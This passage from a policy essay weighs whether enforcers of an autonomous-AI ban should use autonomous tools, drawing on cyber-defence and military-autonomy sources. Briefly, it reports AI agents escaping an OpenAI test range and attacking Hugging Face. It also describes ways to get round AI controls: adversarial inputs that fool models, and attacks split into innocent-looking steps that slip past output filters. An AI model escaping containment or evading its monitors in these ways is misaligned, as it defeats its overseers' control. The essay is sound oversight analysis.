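The most direct argument for autonomous enforcement tools comes from computer security. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) starts from how AI changes the economics of attack. Designing an attack on a particular system used to take skilled people a lot of time, so attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or used crude automated tools against many. AI agents can tailor an attack to each of thousands of systems at almost no extra cost. They don't have to be good at it, because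 an attacker who targets 10,000 systems and fails 99 times in 100 still breaks into 100 of them.

The usual safeguards do little to stop this. Developers can remove malicious code from a model's training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests or filter its answers. But someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can retrain it and leave out the filters. Cleaning the training data is also a weak safeguard because a model that reasons well about software can work out an attack it has never seen. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need their own offensive agents to attack the defenders' systems first and find the flaws that real attackers would probably use. People already test systems this way, but the paper argues that only AI agents can do it on the attackers' scale.

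The paper supports that claim by reasoning about costs and reports no experiment comparing supervised agents with unsupervised ones. The benchmark results it collected in February 2026 were mixed. On one test that gave agents a whole software project, the best agent produced an input that triggered the flaw in 28.9 per cent of cases. OpenAI's later results on a different hacking benchmark suggest that this weakness may not last.

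Zhuo and colleagues also propose much less than an autonomous police force. Their offensive agents would stay inside audited *cyber ranges*, which are replicas of real systems with no internet connection and a tamper-evident log of every action. Developers would test each version of an agent and use the results to decide where it may run. The agents' discoveries would become software fixes and tests, and only separate agents limited to detecting, diagnosing and fixing flaws would leave the range. Human review causes little delay in a range, because most of it happens before any attack. But the range must contain its agents, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test that OpenAI believed it had sealed off.

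Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) made a military version of the argument earlier, in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*. They expect each side in a war to try to observe, decide and act faster than the other. People will approve each action at first, but as the AI improves they will only supervise it, then only switch it on, and finally only study its records after the fighting. Along the way, systems that rely less on human decisions "will begin to dominate".

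This prediction rests mainly on an analogy with unarmed combat. Two fighters can think while they size each other up, but once they exchange blows they rely on trained reflexes, because thinking is too slow. Similarly, machines would take over the fast exchanges first and the sizing-up later. Feldman and colleagues restrict the analogy to evenly matched opponents, so it hardly applies to enforcers with many times the defector's resources. They also predict this only if no treaty prevents it, and they would rather prohibit autonomous weapons. Their paper therefore supports a ban at least as much as it supports autonomous enforcers.

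Enforcers might take the humans out of their tools before they start to lose. Bostrom points out that a power that expects its rivals to outcompete it may give up the activities it values before they overrun it. This could be rational. If autonomous tools take a year to build and test, and the enforcers expect their margin to fall below M in ten months, they needed to start two months ago, even though they still win every case.

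American military doctrine may be an early example. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision of the rules for choosing targets that the Pentagon approved in April. The revised text says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. If that is accurate, the doctrine is evidence of what planners expect rather than of current practice.

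Bostrom's point explains why enforcers might take the humans out of their tools, but it doesn't show that they should. Two rivals who each expect the other to remove its humans may both do so, even though neither wanted to.

### The case against

An enforcement body that runs autonomous AI does what it forbids others to do. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the ban. If the ban is meant to protect human-AI hybrids from economic competition, exempting a body that sells nothing does little harm. Societies already make a similar exemption when they let the police carry weapons that other people may not. But if the ban is meant to keep people in charge, the exemption would give software the power to coerce everyone else, which is the power people most need to keep.

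The enforcers would also need AI that they could trust to run alone, because otherwise they would be giving weapons and legal powers to a system that might misuse them. If they had such AI, the ban would lose part, but not all, of its justification, because the danger of AI escaping control would be smaller. Perfectly obedient software could still displace people from every job, as in Bostrom's outsourcing argument, and the supervisor's safe system would not make the trading firm's system safe. The supervisor could consistently hold that its own AI is trustworthy and that most people's is not, but it would have to convince a public that cannot easily check.

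Feldman and colleagues describe how small changes to an input can make an AI system misread it. For example, a person wearing a specially designed picture can fool software that identifies people in images. If the enforcers made their tool by retraining a public model, a defector could download the original and search for inputs that fool it. Many of these would probably fool the enforcers' tool too, because this kind of retraining changes only a small part of the network. If every enforcement office used the same model, the same input would fool all of them. Feldman and colleagues recommend maintaining several different models for the same task. A human reviewer gives some of the same protection, because people and AI tend to make different mistakes.

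A leak could lower the enforcers' chance of winning by more than unbundling raises it. Suppose the supervisor has a twentyfold lead because it has four times as much hardware as the firm and its software is five times as efficient. If the firm obtains the software, the lead falls to fourfold. The supervisor would then have only a 94 per cent chance of winning, even with no humans left in its tools. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that models behind access controls can leak, and that other people can copy or independently rebuild them.

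The remaining danger is that whoever controls the enforcers' AI uses it to take power. Enforcers strong enough to beat every defector might also be too strong for anyone else to stop. If they need hundreds of human reviewers to operate, each reviewer has a chance to refuse an unlawful order or tell someone about it, but an autonomous force needs only a few people with the right passwords. Bostrom warns about a permanent oppressive regime under a world government, but the risk is greater for any government whose police no longer need many people's cooperation.

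### Automating all but a thousandth of the work

Enforcers can get most of the speed gained by unbundling without removing people completely. If an investigation would take an unaided person 1,000 hours, autonomous AI that works 1,000 times faster would finish it in one hour. If people do 1 per cent of the work, they spend 10 hours on it and the software about one, so the case takes about 11 hours. If they do 0.1 per cent, people and software each spend about one hour, and the case takes about two.

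The table applies this to the running example, in which the supervisor has 20 times the trading firm's effective compute and M is 10 for a 99 per cent chance of winning. As before, the numbers are invented and based on the assumption that people decide as well as the software would.

| Share left to people | H | Capability margin | Chance of winning | Lead needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 1.8 | 77% | 110 |
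| 0.1% | 2 | 10 | 99% | 20 |
| None | 1 | 20 | 99.8% | 10 |

When H is 2, the supervisor's existing lead is just enough. Removing the last hour of human work would raise the supervisor's chance of winning by less than one percentage point.

The gap is wider if the supervisor is slow to find the firm. Suppose the firm's compute doubles every month and the supervisor's doubles every year. If the supervisor takes a month to find the firm, its chance falls to about 97 per cent with H at 2 and stays at 99 per cent with no humans. To allow for a six-month response, it would need a starting lead of about 5,000 with H at 11, 900 at 2 and 450 at 1. Cutting the human share from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent gives the supervisor about 2.7 more months to respond, and removing the rest gives it about one more.

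These gains depend on someone being available. If the case needs a person at midnight and waits eight hours for one, it takes ten hours instead of two, and H is 10. Partial unbundling therefore still needs staff on duty around the clock, though only about a tenth as many.

Faster AI would also undo the gain. If the software became ten times faster, people would have to do their part of the whole case in six minutes to keep H at 2. After another tenfold improvement, they would have 36 seconds. Holding H at 2 keeps people in the system for now but gradually leaves them too little time to decide anything.

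### Rules made beforehand, review afterwards

Investigators who give up nine of their ten hours on a case can spend that time before the case begins or after it ends, when nothing has to wait for them. The American navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, relies on this kind of preparation. Feldman and colleagues describe how, before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the coming mission and prepares sets of rules for semi-automatic and fully automatic operation. The captain can then activate a set when it is needed.

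Feldman and colleagues think people will be able to judge most actions of fast weapons only in hindsight, so they want detailed records that link each action to the information behind it. They also doubt the value of last-minute approval. When the top option on a system's ranked list is usually right, operators soon start selecting it without thinking, especially under time pressure. They cite excessive trust in the system as a contributing factor in friendly-fire losses from Patriot missiles in Iraq. Time spent writing good rules may be worth more than the same time spent on hurried approvals.

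A rule made beforehand counts as a human decision only if it determines what the software does in each case. If an investigator orders the software to freeze any account that receives more than $1 million from a listed firm and forwards it within a minute, the investigator has decided what happens to those accounts. An order to stop money laundering only sets a goal, and software that plans its own way to a goal is autonomous AI. The specific rule leaves the decision with a human, but the trading firm can evade it by waiting two minutes before forwarding the money.

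The United States' written policy on how much weapons may do by themselves is Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012 and was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials normally have to review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its use.

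The directive exempts certain *operator-supervised* weapons from that review. These weapons select and engage targets by themselves while an operator watches and can stop them. Among other things, the exemption covers defending staffed bases and ships against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. It applies to targets such as missiles, not people. An equivalent for the supervisor would be software that blocks intruders from the supervisor's own network while a staff member watches. The case for speed is strong there, because the supervisor owns the network and the intruder has chosen when to attack. The exemption would not permit the supervisor to send the same software into other people's computers.

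This policy is due to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026 and notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have become public by early October.

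A yearly review would suit the enforcers too, because faster AI changes H. The review's value depends on stable definitions. According to Just Security, people routinely confuse operator-supervised systems with other kinds of autonomous weapon, so an exemption written for one kind could spread to the rest. CSIS wants the rules to treat the whole *kill chain*, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Enforcers have the same reason to look at the whole sequence, because if every tool in an investigation is exempt on the grounds that its own task is minor, the investigation could run from suspicion to seizure without any human decision.

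### Fast steps, expiring powers and narrow tools

Enforcers can also divide the work by how quickly each step has to happen and whether they could undo a mistake. The table gives one possible division for the supervisor.

| Step | Can it wait for a person? | Can the supervisor undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a payment for 24 hours | No | Yes, at some cost | Software, with review afterwards |
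| Disconnect a suspect server | Often not | Usually | Software, within a fixed limit |
| Name the offender | Usually | Not fully | A person |
| Seize the machines | Yes, once they are disconnected | Partly | A person |
| Destroy the only copy of the data | Yes | No | A person |

The automatic steps leave time for the human ones. Once the software has disconnected a server, investigators lose very little by taking the 48 hours they need to check the evidence. A stock exchange's circuit breaker is similar but follows a fixed rule, whereas the supervisor's software would use its own judgement about whom to stop. Both work only on connections or payments that the people in charge can interrupt.

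Steps that are harmless one at a time may do lasting damage together. Holding one customer's payments for a day is a nuisance, but holding every payment at a large bank could cause a panic that releasing the money would not undo. Zhuo and colleagues make the same objection to filters that check an AI agent's outputs separately, since an attack can consist entirely of steps that look innocent. The supervisor could therefore require approval before its software holds more than 100 accounts at a time. A defector might then provoke 100 false alarms before moving its own money, so somebody would have to be ready to raise the limit.

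Time limits on the enforcers' powers are another safeguard, and American counter-drone policy has a recent example. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 that directs officials to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Operators can then use a system while the longer paperwork continues. The memorandum does not change the rules for using counter-drone systems in operations.

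It also makes refusal harder. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If an authority does not answer within 30 days, the applicant must notify the Secretary's office. These rules make sense for an army worried about drones. An enforcement body that wanted to keep people in charge could reverse the burden, so that its autonomous powers ended unless someone signed an explanation for renewing them. Without that requirement, twelve routine renewals would extend a 30-day emergency power to about a year.

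Expiry has a drawback if opponents know the date. Feldman and colleagues warn that an adversary's AI may treat the shutdown of an automated system as a weakness to exploit. The trading firm could wait until the supervisor's powers lapsed. Tying those powers to a particular case would avoid this, because the software would keep them until the case closed.

Narrow tools limit what an autonomous system can do if something goes wrong. The repair agents proposed by Zhuo and colleagues could find and fix flaws at machine speed without having the tools to attack anyone. A more ambitious design would divide all enforcement into thousands of small tasks, each done by an AI system that sees only its own inputs and keeps no memory of earlier jobs. One might look for unusual electricity use and another compare shipping records. None would have enough information to plan a betrayal, and other systems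 would check their work before people reviewed the evidence.

Such a design might be too rigid for police work. A capable defector could learn what falls between the narrow tasks and hide there. The enforcer also has to combine the results of those tasks. Having a person do this brings back the delay, and if a general AI does it, the whole system is autonomous even though its parts are narrow.

Enforcers can sometimes get better tools without giving AI more freedom. OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers vetted defenders less restricted access to its models' cyber capabilities. Such access would have helped the investigators at Hugging Face, whose requests commercial models refused in July. It raises R without changing H, because a person can still direct every step. However, each additional vetted organisation gives defectors another place from which they could steal access. Stolen access would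 be a smaller loss than a leaked model, because the developer keeps the model on its own machines and can close the account.

### Alliances and safety pacts

Bostrom suggests two arrangements that would let a less efficient kind of mind survive among more efficient ones. The simpler is an alliance. Coalitions might include both kinds of mind and bargain for the support of agents that had not yet joined one. He sees no reason to expect a war with all the efficient agents on one side. If advanced minds could prove that they had committed themselves permanently, perhaps by letting others scan them, some of the less efficient agents could make a good deal with the coalition that eventually won. Their allies could never betray them, so they would be permanently safe.

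Bostrom calls this a costly and risky detour, and would rather create a single stable order without the war. He assumes that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone, and he expects only some of the less efficient agents to get a good deal. The hybrids would also need something to offer, such as compute or legal authority, while the stronger parties still need them. Proving commitment is the hardest part, because nobody can yet inspect an AI system and verify what it will do for the rest of its existence.

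The supervisor could keep half of its compute for its own hybrids, with H at 11, and lend the other half to an autonomous ally. The hybrids would contribute a margin of 10/11, or about 0.9, and the ally would contribute 10, for a total of 10.9, slightly more than the required 10. But the ally would supply about 92 per cent of the force, so it would hardly need the supervisor if it decided to end the alliance.

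Bostrom's other arrangement, a *safety pact*, is for people who enhance their own minds and worry that the change might alter their values. Before the change, they give someone they trust the power to reverse it if they would not have approved of the result. An uploaded person could give this power to a copy of themselves for a fixed period.

Enforcers could make a pact like this before they took the humans out of their tools. A separate group of people would watch the autonomous tools for, say, 90 days and could restore human approval at any time. The old reviewers would have to stay employed and in practice so that they could resume their work if needed.

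The overseers would face the same problem as the enforcers, since they would be slow people trying to control fast software. They could not expect to win a contest against it, so they would need an arrangement that avoids one. If the software could run only on chips whose licences the overseers renewed, they could stop it by letting the licences expire. This lowers M for the overseers, provided that the software cannot copy itself to other chips. They would still have to notice that something was wrong, and much of their information would come from the software.

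### Leaving the policing to aligned AI

Some people would go further and give the whole job to AI. They expect hardware controls to fail eventually, once a dangerous system needs so few chips that it fits in almost any room. They would then rely on larger, more capable AI systems, running in secure, closely monitored data centres, to hunt down the smaller rogue systems and anyone who helped them. These police systems would have to be *aligned*, meaning that they reliably pursued the goals their makers intended.

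This plan makes good use of a lead in compute, because no human handicap reduces that lead and the police systems could watch far more places at once than any human force.

The plan depends on solving alignment before dangerous systems become small enough to hide. It also leaves little room for error, because a flaw in the police might not become clear until they missed a rogue system or joined it. Supporters could give the police narrow tasks at first and broader ones as they proved reliable, but that record would be weak evidence of how they would behave once nobody could overrule them.

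Under the definitions used here, hybrids would no longer be the enforcers. A system that plans and carries out its own investigations is autonomous AI even if people wrote the law and read its reports. People might accept this, forbid autonomous AI everywhere else, and keep making their own decisions about work, trade and government, much as citizens today leave policing to others. The ban would then depend on a machine that people did not control case by case.

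Their position would be stronger if they owned the data centres, set the budget and could replace the system with one from a different developer. They could then switch everything off, as OpenAI could in July, with the same risk of doing so too late.
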